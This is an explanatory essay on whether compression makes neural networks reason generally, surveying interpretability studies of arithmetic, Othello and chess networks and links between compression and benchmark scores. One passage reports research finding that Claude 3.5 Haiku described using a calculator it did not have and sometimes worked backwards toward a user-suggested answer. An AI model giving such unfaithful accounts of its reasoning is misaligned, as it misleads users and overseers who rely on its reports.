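| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits wasted per image | Total for 10,000 images | Total for 1 million | Total for 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 101,000 | 10,001,000 |
| Shape | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,100 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Shape, colour and watermark | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

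The shape rule gives the shortest total description length only between 100,000 and 9 million images. In the real experiments, the networks switched to shape earlier when colour was made less reliable, and switched away from it later when more watermark patterns were added. Where watermarks were available, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data.

The high correlation is partly a result of the method. Marty and colleagues measure a rule's length by how quickly a network learns it, then use that length to predict what a network will learn. This is still a real prediction, since they estimate the length on separate data, but a "short" rule here is one that this kind of network learns quickly, which may not be the same as a short program. Real networks also moved gradually from one clue to another, whereas the ideal compressor switches all at once.

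In modular addition, once the training set is large enough to make the general rule the shortest description, it stays the shortest as data is added, because no other rule predicts the answers better. More data might displace the shape rule, because another rule could predict better.

### Carrying something over to a new task

An algorithm for one task is far from general reasoning. If compression produced something more general, we would expect a compressed network to do better on tasks it had not trained on. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), using an idea from biology. The human genome holds about a billion bits, but listing every connection in the cortex might take $10^{15}$ bits. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, and these rules might keep only what is most useful.

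The artificial genome is a small network that generates a large one. Each unit in the large network has a binary label. The small network receives the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network. In each training cycle, the large network trains on its task for a few steps, the small network learns to reproduce the resulting weights, and the large network starts the next cycle from the reproduced weights.

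| Task | Compression | Score before any further training | Score of the fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 492 times | almost as good | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9 times | almost as good | – |

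An untrained network would get about 10% on the first three rows. For digits, a genome of about 2,000 parameters can therefore specify a good 600,000-parameter network. The regenerated network still runs at full size, so this result shows that a short description can produce the network, but not that the network carries out a short procedure.

The results on new tasks were mixed. With a genome trained on handwritten digits, a network learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than from scratch. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that digits are too simple to require general features of images. A genome trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as a direct copy of the full network, which has 92 times as many parameters. When they carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while the uncompressed version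 took 4.8. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

The cheetah results were similar. Uncompressed networks often earned reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while compressed ones learned to run normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than the uncompressed ones.

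Compression thus preserved useful parts and removed some tricks specific to one task. But in the image experiments, the parts that carried over came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features such as Hinton's edges. A heuristic library would contain these detectors too. The new tasks were also similar to the old ones, since the network still had to classify images or make the same body run.

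The puzzles that CompressARC tries to solve differ much more from one another, because each has its own hidden rule. Liao and Gu examined its solution to one puzzle, in which each box in a divided grid needs a colour. After 50 training steps the network had copied the dividing lines, and after 350 it gave the boxes on each side the right colour. Its compressed description of the puzzle held the positions of the lines and a table that paired directions with colours, much as a person might write down the rule. In some other runs, however, the pressure to compress removed a necessary piece of information, and the network usually failed.

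CompressARC could crop grids, fill in missing areas and connect dots with lines. It could not count, rotate or rescale a shape, repeat an operation many times, extend a pattern over a long distance or simulate an agent's behaviour. Liao and Gu believe that each of its abilities comes from particular layers they designed for it. If so, compressing the puzzles led the network to combine some of the abilities it already had, but did not create the missing ones. An internal search also needs repetition and planning, and the network passes each puzzle through its core layers only four times.

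The network starts from scratch on each puzzle, so training doesn't reward finding a method that works on several. The puzzles share only the network's design. In the short program Liao and Gu envision, this design appears once, while a new version of the other parts is needed for each puzzle, so a more elaborate design adds less length than it saves elsewhere. People therefore did the compression across puzzles by hand, when they designed the network. Liao and Gu suggest that sharing one set of weights across all the puzzles would shorten the program further, but they didn't try it because training on all the puzzles in parallel would have slowed their research.

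None of these experiments shows general reasoning across tasks. Sharing weights across puzzles would be a step toward testing for it, because a method common to many puzzles would then save bits. The test would also need to compare networks under different amounts of compression pressure on kinds of puzzles absent from training, to see whether the more compressed networks solve more of them.

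## What has been found inside trained models

The networks in the previous section learned small tasks under pressure that researchers controlled. Language models and game-playing networks learn from far more data, under pressure that nobody sets precisely. Researchers have to work out afterwards which methods these networks learned. A heuristic library should appear as many separate parts, each responding to its own pattern in the input. A general algorithm should appear as one computation applied to every input, and internal search should appear as a comparison between candidate answers. Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic and board games, where researchers know the right answers.

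### The neurons that subtract

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a block of neurons, which each respond to some pattern at a single token. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts that matter for arithmetic in four language models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The researchers replaced some of the network's activity to see what changed. They ran a model on "226 − 68 =" and on an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =". Then they repeated the first run but gave one part, say a single attention head, the activity it had in the second. If 158 became less likely and 38 more likely, that part was involved in the calculation. They repeated this for every part to find a circuit, a small set of parts that does most of the calculation.

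The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B was tested by holding everything outside it at its average activity over many arithmetic problems. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is a model with every part held at its average and 1 is the intact model. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough. That makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each of the four operations, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of them to a simple heuristic. Some respond when one of the numbers or the answer lies in a certain range, and others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers.

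For "226 − 68 =", the circuit works roughly like this:

1. Neurons in the first layer add information about each number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68.
2. Three attention heads copy 226, the minus sign and 68 to the position of the equals sign, where the model produces its answer.
3. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position respond to patterns in the whole problem. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180, mentioned earlier, is in layer 24, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.
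4. Other neurons raise other sets of answers. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they lift it above its rivals.

A few rules of this kind can narrow the possible answers to one. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, a rule for answers that end in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule for answers with a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 would leave only 158.

Nikankin and colleagues then removed all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on problems that didn't. Several other heuristics still favoured the right answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. Removing neurons from the heuristics that should apply to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons.

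They also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This suggests that the errors come from imprecise rules rather than gaps in the library, so adding more rules might not fix them.

### Categories, tokens and weak adders

Nikankin and colleagues defined the categories of heuristics themselves after looking at what the neurons did, and they warn that human abstractions may not match the model's, so the 91% figure calls for some caution. A neuron counted as a match if the heuristic fitted at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly, and the list of heuristics included ranges of many widths and positions and remainders for 11 different divisors. With so many options, a neuron with a complicated response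 could approximately match one of them. The removal experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the categories predict which problems the model will do worse on.

Llama3 treats every number up to about 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that column addition needs. Models that read numbers digit by digit might learn a different way to add.

The four models also differ a lot in how well they do arithmetic. These are the shares of problems they got right, with numbers from 0 to 300:

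| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two weaker models are worse at division than their scores suggest, because the task ignores remainders and half of the problems have the answer 0.

Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of a competing mechanism in Pythia, or that its heuristics later give way to an algorithm, as memorized answers do in grokking. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different points in its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow the heuristics from step 23,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually. The neurons that remained at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics'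 total contribution at each point, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer cut accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

That is good evidence about Pythia. But a model that gets 30% of additions right at the end of training is a poor place to look for a general algorithm, and the experiment can't show what happens in a model that learns to add almost perfectly.

### Two paths and a helix

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's research on how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first might place the sum between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, so the answer must be 95. This method is very close to the 300-rule library for addition.

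Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe what looks much more like a single procedure. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models store a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a line with four circles. The point's position along the line records the number's size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the position on the 10-number circle records the last digit, and the position on the 2-number circle records whether the number is odd or even.

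The models then seem to add by rotation, as in the clock procedure for modular addition. On the circle with ten steps, 37 is at seven tenths of a turn and 48 is at eight tenths, so together they make one and a half turns, which is the position for 5. On the circle with 100 steps, they add up to 85 hundredths of a turn. 85 and 185 share that position on the circle but have different positions on the line. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

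Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the model's activity with the activity the helix formula predicts. In GPT-J, this restored the right answer almost as well as the real activity did. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. They couldn't isolate the most important step, in which the model combines two helices into a third, but they suspect it uses the usual formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B. On some other tasks, such as integer division by 5, the helix explained less than a general-purpose statistical fit.

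The two papers may partly be describing the same neurons, although they seem to disagree. A neuron that tracks the sum's position on a ten-step circle is most active when the answer has a particular last digit. It could be called a last-digit heuristic based on a plot of its activity, or part of a clock based on waves fitted to that activity. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such waves are only part of the explanation because many other heuristics contribute. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock could be one method among several.

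The range of numbers also differs. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when the numbers went up to 99 and the prompt included some instructions, but 23% when they went up to 300 and the prompt had no instructions. Its internal representation changes abruptly at 100, so the helix may describe only the part of the range that GPT-J handles best.

### When votes amount to an algorithm

If heuristics combine this reliably, one could argue that together they are the algorithm. A reader's comment on the forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) makes this case with the example of an electronic adder. A fast adder consists of simple logic gates that work at the same time. Each gate performs a small local check, and inspecting them one by one reveals no sequence of steps, yet the circuit adds correctly.

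The comment then uses an idea from complexity theory. A circuit has a fixed size, so adding longer numbers takes a larger circuit, and the circuits for different lengths could in principle have nothing in common. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate the circuit for every length. On this view, a set of heuristics amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them.

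By that test, the 300-rule library can reasonably be called an algorithm, because two sentences are enough to describe it and extend it to longer numbers. However, the network stores the rules, not the two sentences. If it has learned the rules for sums up to 1,999, nothing in its weights produces the rules for larger sums, so it has to learn them from more examples. Compression pressure acts on the description that the network stores, so the library still takes up its full space even though a shorter description exists.

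Mistakes on inputs within the training range are weak evidence about whether a model uses a general algorithm. Llama3-8B gets about one addition in 33 wrong, while column addition done correctly always gives the right answer. But GPT-J gets almost a fifth of its sums wrong on the range where it seems to use the clock algorithm, so a network can carry out a good procedure imprecisely. Inputs outside the training range are a better test, because a general algorithm should still work there.

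A model that receives numbers as separate digits doesn't necessarily add them digit by digit either. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 127 written in binary, with one token per binary digit. It trained on three quarters of the 16,384 possible sums and, within 50 passes through that data, was almost perfectly accurate on the rest. They argue that the model converts the digits into quantities, adds the quantities and converts the result back, instead of carrying from column to column.

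They also gave the network random answers, which it could only memorize. After 1,000 passes it had learned just 87.8% of them. Storing all the random answers would take about 98,000 bits, while a network with 701,000 parameters could hold about 2.5 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. The network had ample room for a table of answers, but it learned the real sums much faster than it memorized random ones. As in modular addition, the pressure towards a rule came from how the network learns, not from a lack of space.

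### Local rules on an Othello board

In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight or diagonal run of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown the board.

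Even so, researchers can read the board from the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a particular fact, such as whether a square holds one of the current player's discs. When they edit the activity so that the probe's output corresponds to a different board, the model's predicted moves change to match. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that the models learned very similar board features, with an accuracy of up to 99%.

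*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* concludes that the network probably computes its internal board with many independent rules, each for a small area, even though an internal board sounds like the small-scale model of reality that Hinton and others expected to find. Under one rule, roughly, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The network's internal estimate for a square often goes up and down from layer to layer before it settles.

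The rules for legal moves are similar. A move to a square is legal if the board contains at least one of a small number of patterns. Each pattern is a run of opposing discs of a certain length in one of eight directions, with the player's own disc at the end. The board has 1,036 of these patterns. The post reports 610 neurons that each detect a group of them almost perfectly, and neurons in three layers cover about three quarters of all the patterns. Each of these neurons is tied to one square, although the same rule applies to every square.

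At 100 bits each, 1,036 patterns would take up about 100,000 of the network's roughly 90 million bits of capacity. The post notes that OthelloGPT seems much too large for its task, and that a smaller network might have to learn real algorithms. In the post's experiments, removing a pattern neuron in the middle layers changed the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average, which implies that many neurons contribute to each prediction. The post also says its results can't rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

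The network's limited depth is another reason for the local rules, separate from space. The obvious way to work out the board is to replay the game, which can take up to 60 moves in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't look up the finished board after the previous move, because it computes the boards for all moves at the same time, layer by layer. A commenter on the post argued that it therefore has to work with half-finished information that is probably true. This is a concrete case of the earlier objection about loops. With enough training data, a network that can't run a loop may still get very close to the right answer with a library. OthelloGPT's top prediction is an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, while a simple program for the rules would never predict one.

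Later work on the same network has looked at more complicated features. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules that check whether a run of a certain number of discs in a given direction should change colour. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports features for stability, a concept related to control of the board and long-term planning. These are still individual features, but stability depends on what could happen later in the game.

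### Looking ahead in chess

Predicting a legal Othello move takes no strategy, but a good chess move often depends on what happens several moves later. Chess is therefore a better place to look for internal search, which Hubinger and colleagues thought plausible there. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for it in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. The engine normally combines a network with a tree search, but they studied the part of the network that suggests moves in a single pass.

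They chose puzzles with one clearly best line of play that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. Such a line starts with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. The network handles each square of the board as a separate token, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time:

- They replaced the activity on one square with the activity from a slightly altered board. The square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move.
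- They found attention heads that carry information back from that square to the square of the first move. Blocking a single such connection made the right move much less likely.
- They trained a probe to predict the player's second move from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

These results show that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. A library of rules about the current position wouldn't need to do that. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extends this to board positions up to seven moves ahead and reports that the network considers several possible lines. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. Considering several lines is closer to search, but showing search fully would also require evidence that the network scores the lines and picks the best.

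Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. They read off the move that the same network would choose after each of its 15 layers. Early layers favour simple captures, and later ones favour checks and more complicated moves. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. Almost half of the lost solutions led to checkmate.

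Look-ahead worked in these positions much as it did in the solved ones. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Its last layers increasingly favoured features such as king safety over aggressive ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to counter this preference, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the lost cases.

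"Don't give away pieces" is an excellent heuristic because most sacrifices are mistakes. Training seems to have produced both look-ahead and a library of such rules. The early commenter on Vendrov's post expected heuristics to guide a search, but here they also sometimes seem to override it.

The chess result is stronger evidence for internal search than anything from arithmetic, but chess is a favourable case for finding it. For each position, Leela learns to match how often an external tree search visited each move, so training directly rewards it for reproducing the results of a search. Sandmann and colleagues also cite evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, where success again depends on thinking ahead.

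### Removing what a network memorized

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorization from more general abilities in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their work covered many tasks at once, rather than a single task such as arithmetic, Othello or chess.

They measured curvature, which is roughly how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. A direction that stores one memorized text has high curvature for that text and almost none for any other, so its average curvature over many texts is very low. For example, if a direction matters for only one text in a million, and its curvature there is 1,000 times what a shared direction has for every text, its average curvature is only a thousandth as high. Directions with high average curvature are therefore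 the ones that many texts share.

Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from three of the model's 32 layers and tested what remained:

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

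The edited model's recall fell most for rare facts. Its accuracy at naming the heads of companies dropped by 78%, while it could still name the largest cities of most countries. In one school problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model, with 20, 80 and 160 sheep in three cities, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic appears to depend on narrow, specialized structure and reasoning on shared structure, but this doesn't establish that the model has both a library and something more general. Curvature measures how widely the network uses a direction, not whether the direction belongs to a rule or an algorithm. The arithmetic result fits the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, but it would also fit a perfect column-addition algorithm, because most texts contain no sums and any machinery for adding would have low average curvature. Merullo and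 colleagues acknowledge that the directions they removed could hold "precise and sophisticated structure" rather than memorized patterns.

The second half is more relevant to the compression argument, because strong compression should produce machinery that many tasks share. But the researchers chose the three layers because editing them suppressed recitation, so the model's logical abilities may depend mostly on the other 29. The percentages can also understate a loss on questions with few possible answers. A model that falls from 80% to 76% on true-or-false questions keeps 95% of its score but loses 13% of its lead over guessing.

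Even so, the experiment gives some support to Karpathy's idea that knowledge and reasoning are partly separable. The researchers suggest that it might be possible to train smaller models that specialize in reasoning. They also edited an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels for a tenth of its training images. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, which suggests that some of the memorized material had been lowering its accuracy.

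### From these models to the models of 2026

The language models in these studies all predate 2026. GPT-J came out in 2021, and even Llama3-70B is far smaller than today's largest open models. A larger network has room for both more heuristics and better algorithms, so size alone doesn't tell us which to expect. One small clue is that Llama3-70B was much better at multiplication than Llama3-8B, yet heuristics were at least as important in it. Nikankin and colleagues think the larger model may simply have developed a more sophisticated bag of heuristics. But Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, and that models which split numbers into digits must need extra steps to combine them.

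The arithmetic experiments also look at answers that the model produces in one pass, as a single token. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so each pass can handle a smaller problem. To add two ten-digit numbers this way, a model only needs to add one column at a time and write down the carry. If it were only as accurate on each column as Llama3-8B is on three-digit sums, it would get all ten columns right 74% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per column, it would get them all right 99% of the time. The model could then carry out a general algorithm, using the text as its memory, even though each pass relied on a library of heuristics. Finding heuristics inside a single pass therefore tells us little about what such a model can do over thousands of passes.

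However, a model's written steps don't always reflect its calculation. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did calculate the square root of 64 when finding the square root of 0.64. When finding the cosine of a large number, its output described using a calculator that it didn't have. If a user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that led there. So a column addition in a model's output doesn't prove that the model followed those steps. Researchers still have to look inside the model, or change a written step and see whether the answer changes.

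*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also reports a form of planning in a language model. When Claude writes a rhyming line, it chooses the last word first and then writes the words that lead to it. Like the chess network, it uses something that comes later to choose what comes next. Claude was trained mainly to predict text, which favours planning less than learning from a tree search does.

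Evidence that a network uses a single reasoner for all tasks would have to come from parts it uses for unrelated kinds of problem. The most detailed comparison so far covers only closely related problems. In Llama3-8B, the same three attention heads serve all four arithmetic operations, but roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation are specific to that operation. A model that compressed arithmetic as far as possible would probably reuse most of what it uses for addition to do subtraction, as people do when they check a subtraction by adding.

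## Whether better compressors reason better

If compression is what makes a system general, models that compress text into fewer bits should do better on tests of reasoning. Researchers can check this without looking inside the models.

### A straight line through 31 models

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues turned language models into working compressors. They used two pretrained models, Llama 2 and Chinchilla, and small transformers that they trained on Wikipedia text. They compared these with gzip and a stronger file compressor, LZMA2, on text, images and recorded speech. Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia far better than gzip, not counting the size of its parameters. The results left open whether better compressors were also better at other tasks.

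A year later, in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues compared compression with benchmark scores for 31 public models. They measured compression in bits per character, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. For each area of ability, they used a separate body of text of roughly 100 million characters or more: web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They chose the most recent text possible because a model that has memorized a text, as the larger networks of Wang and colleagues had, can compress it well whatever its other abilities.

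Across 12 benchmarks, the models' average scores had a correlation of −0.93 with bits per character, where −1 would be a perfect straight line with scores rising as bits fell. A straight line fitted to the data missed a model's score by about 3 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95. The models came from many organizations and had different designs and training data, so the result wasn't limited to one family.

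However, the correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the task. Bits per character on web pages predicted mathematics scores poorly, and bits per character on code predicted knowledge scores poorly. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than either alone. So the result links compressing one kind of text with doing well at related tasks. If one general ability explained both, the choice of text should matter less.

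### Newer models and a curve

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with more advanced code models and found no clear correlation between compression and benchmark scores. They suspected that the scores were misleading. Some developers had mixed practice instructions into the pretraining data, which raised their models' scores. Other models wrote answers that the scoring program couldn't read. On one benchmark, 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers came out empty.

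To make the comparison fairer, Xuyang and colleagues briefly trained every model further on up to 4,995 examples in the right format, which cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers to one. They also added benchmarks for more programming languages and for repairing, explaining and reasoning about code, and measured compression on 17 million characters of code from new GitHub repositories. With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score for models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

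A logarithmic relation means that each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If a certain saving took a weak model from 20% to 25%, the same saving would take a stronger one from 60% to 75%. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. They cite the curve's fitting error of 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. But if the smaller figure is in logarithmic units, as it appears to be, the two aren't directly comparable. The curve also has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.

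The correlation was clearly weaker for single tasks than for the average, and poor for SQL. The correlation also reappeared only after changes to the benchmarks, the text and the models' training. Compression predicts average coding ability quite well under careful conditions, but the relationship is far from universal.

### How much of the input a model keeps

Bits per character measure a model's output, whereas *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) measures compression in the internal activity a model produces as it reads. It uses the information bottleneck, a theory of how much a system should remember about its input if it only needs to predict something else. Ideally, the activity would keep whatever helps predict the next words and discard the rest.

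They estimated each model's complexity (the information its activity carries about the input) and expressivity (the information its activity carries about what comes next). They call expressivity divided by complexity "optimality". A model whose activity held 10 bits about the input and 6 bits about what comes next (invented figures) would have an optimality of 0.6. They treat 1 as the limit, where each bit kept about the input provides one bit about what comes next. The true limit may be lower, since a model may have to keep more than one bit about the input to gain one bit about what comes next.

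Conklin and colleagues tracked the OLMo2 models through training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, both quantities rose at first. Later, as the loss levelled off, the model lost information about its input and moved towards the limit. Estimates for 75 finished models from several families also clustered near the limit. But the estimates come from 10,000 samples of web text and depend on short stretches of context. With four tokens of context, some models appear to cross the limit, which is impossible, so those estimates are too noisy to show exactly how close the models come.

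The 1-billion-parameter version never approached the limit. It learned to predict, then slowly drifted away from the limit. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family also failed to reach it. A small Pythia model did better, perhaps because it had trained on only about 7% as much text. If having few parameters forced networks to compress in this sense, the smallest ones should have compressed the most. Instead, a network seems to need a certain capacity before it can separate useful information from the rest.

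The researchers compared these measures with the average scores of 47 models from six families on six benchmarks. Optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the scores, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' ranking. Expressivity alone had a correlation of only 0.08. Preference information was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, or about 58% of the variation. It measures how much a model's activity differs between answers that raters preferred and answers they rejected. Which information a model keeps therefore seems to matter more for these scores than how efficiently the model compresses it.

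Optimality also predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not on IFEval (correlation 0.07), which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit.

### A gigabyte of Wikipedia in 110 megabytes

Marcus Hutter's contest, the Hutter Prize, is the most literal test of the claim that better compression means more intelligence. Contestants write a program that reproduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia exactly. The rules count the size of the programs as well as the compressed file, and allow at most 10 gigabytes of memory, no graphics processor and about two days on one of the test machines.

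As of April 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. That is about 0.89 bits per character and 5% below the best result of 2019. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, speeds up this line of programs with 15 changes and uses the time saved for a larger neural component.

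These programs combine many simple predictors. *fx-cmix*, the previous winner, has 30 main predictors, which use clues such as whether the current character is inside a bracket, quotation, table or link. A mixing stage then weighs their predictions. *fx2-cmix* added some language processing, a dictionary step and a new order for the articles. Putting similar articles next to each other can shorten the file, but it doesn't give the program any new ability.

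The winning programs are therefore close to a heuristic library, even though the contest penalizes description length. This isn't strong evidence about what networks learn, because people wrote many of the rules. A gigabyte is also very little data. A 5-megabyte general reasoner would have to shorten the file by 5 megabytes to break even, which is almost as much as all the contestants have saved since 2019.

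The contest scores programs only on how well they compress this one file, and a program may fail on any other input. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, a talk about the contest, warns that it must be possible to overfit a system heavily to the file, and asks whether a better score means more intelligence. Hutter replies in the Hutter Prize FAQ that a program that learns its rules from the data will compress other texts well too. In principle, such a program could also answer questions using Mahoney's formula, but its score doesn't depend on whether the answers make sense.

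*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, because the size penalty excludes large models. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte would have to compress 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The essay proposes judging entrants on how well they predict future changes to Wikipedia using a fixed amount of computation.

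Mahoney's benchmark uses the same file without the prize's limits on hardware. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes an entry in which a transformer with 163 million parameters makes all the predictions and learns as it processes the file. It starts from two trained layers, which take up 4.33 megabytes and are copied to make twelve. The entry totals 105,388,353 bytes. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that it takes two graphics processors about a week, and that a dozen compressors combining several methods still do better.

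A mixture of predictors can shorten a file without improving the language model inside it. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) adds an ensemble of other predictors to a small language model and reports 0.723 bits per byte on a document published after the model's training. The gain is real, since the model can't have memorized the document, but nobody would expect it to make the model reason better. The Hutter Prize and compressors like this are evidence against the idea that every gain in compression is a gain in intelligence. They are weaker evidence against the claim that large compression gains in a learned model usually bring other abilities.

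### Size, data and later training

Scale is the most obvious alternative explanation for the correlations. Larger models trained on more text compress better and score higher, so anything that grows with scale will correlate with compression. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that control for the number of parameters, but these don't account for differences in data quality or training method.

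Compression can also improve at a fixed scale. *Parameter Golf*, a blog post about a competition, compares two small models trained for ten minutes on the same data and hardware. Six weeks of improvements by the participants cut the loss from 1.22 to 1.06 bits per byte. When asked to continue a passage about a dead person's car insurance, the weaker model broke down into a string of repeated letters, while the stronger one wrote plausibly about creditors. The stronger model is clearly more fluent, but two samples of text show very little about reasoning.

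Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the claim. After pretraining, developers reward a model for giving right answers instead of for predicting text. Huang and colleagues included only models that had not gone through later training, because a model trained on structured questions and answers no longer predicts arbitrary text well, and because they accepted the common belief that models acquire their intelligence in pretraining. That belief is harder to defend now that further training has raised reasoning scores so much. A model could now get better at mathematics while getting worse at predicting web pages, contrary to what the straight line implies.

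One possible reply is that compression measures a model's potential, so a better compressor would gain more from the same reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that Llama models' pretraining loss predicts their mathematics scores after further training. A stronger test would give identical reinforcement learning to base models that differ in how well they compress, then compare them on unfamiliar problems.

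Conklin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In the Llama family, post-training increased preference information but barely changed complexity. In the Gemma family, only the latest generation showed a consistent increase. Since preference information predicts benchmark scores better than optimality does, some of a model's ability probably comes from changes that barely affect its compression. But post-training includes several methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

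### A library would give the same line

Even without these confounds, a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the better models have general algorithms or larger libraries. Michaud and colleagues' theory of separate skills predicts the correlation without any general reasoner. In it, a model's loss above its minimum is proportional to the share of text that requires a skill the model lacks. If each benchmark question needs one skill, and skills come up as often in the benchmark as in the text, the model fails on the same share of questions, so its score rises linearly as its loss falls.

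Now suppose that each question needs ten independent skills. A model that lacks the right skill 10% of the time has all ten only 35% of the time:

| Share of text that needs a missing skill | Score if a question needs one skill | Score if a question needs ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 3% |
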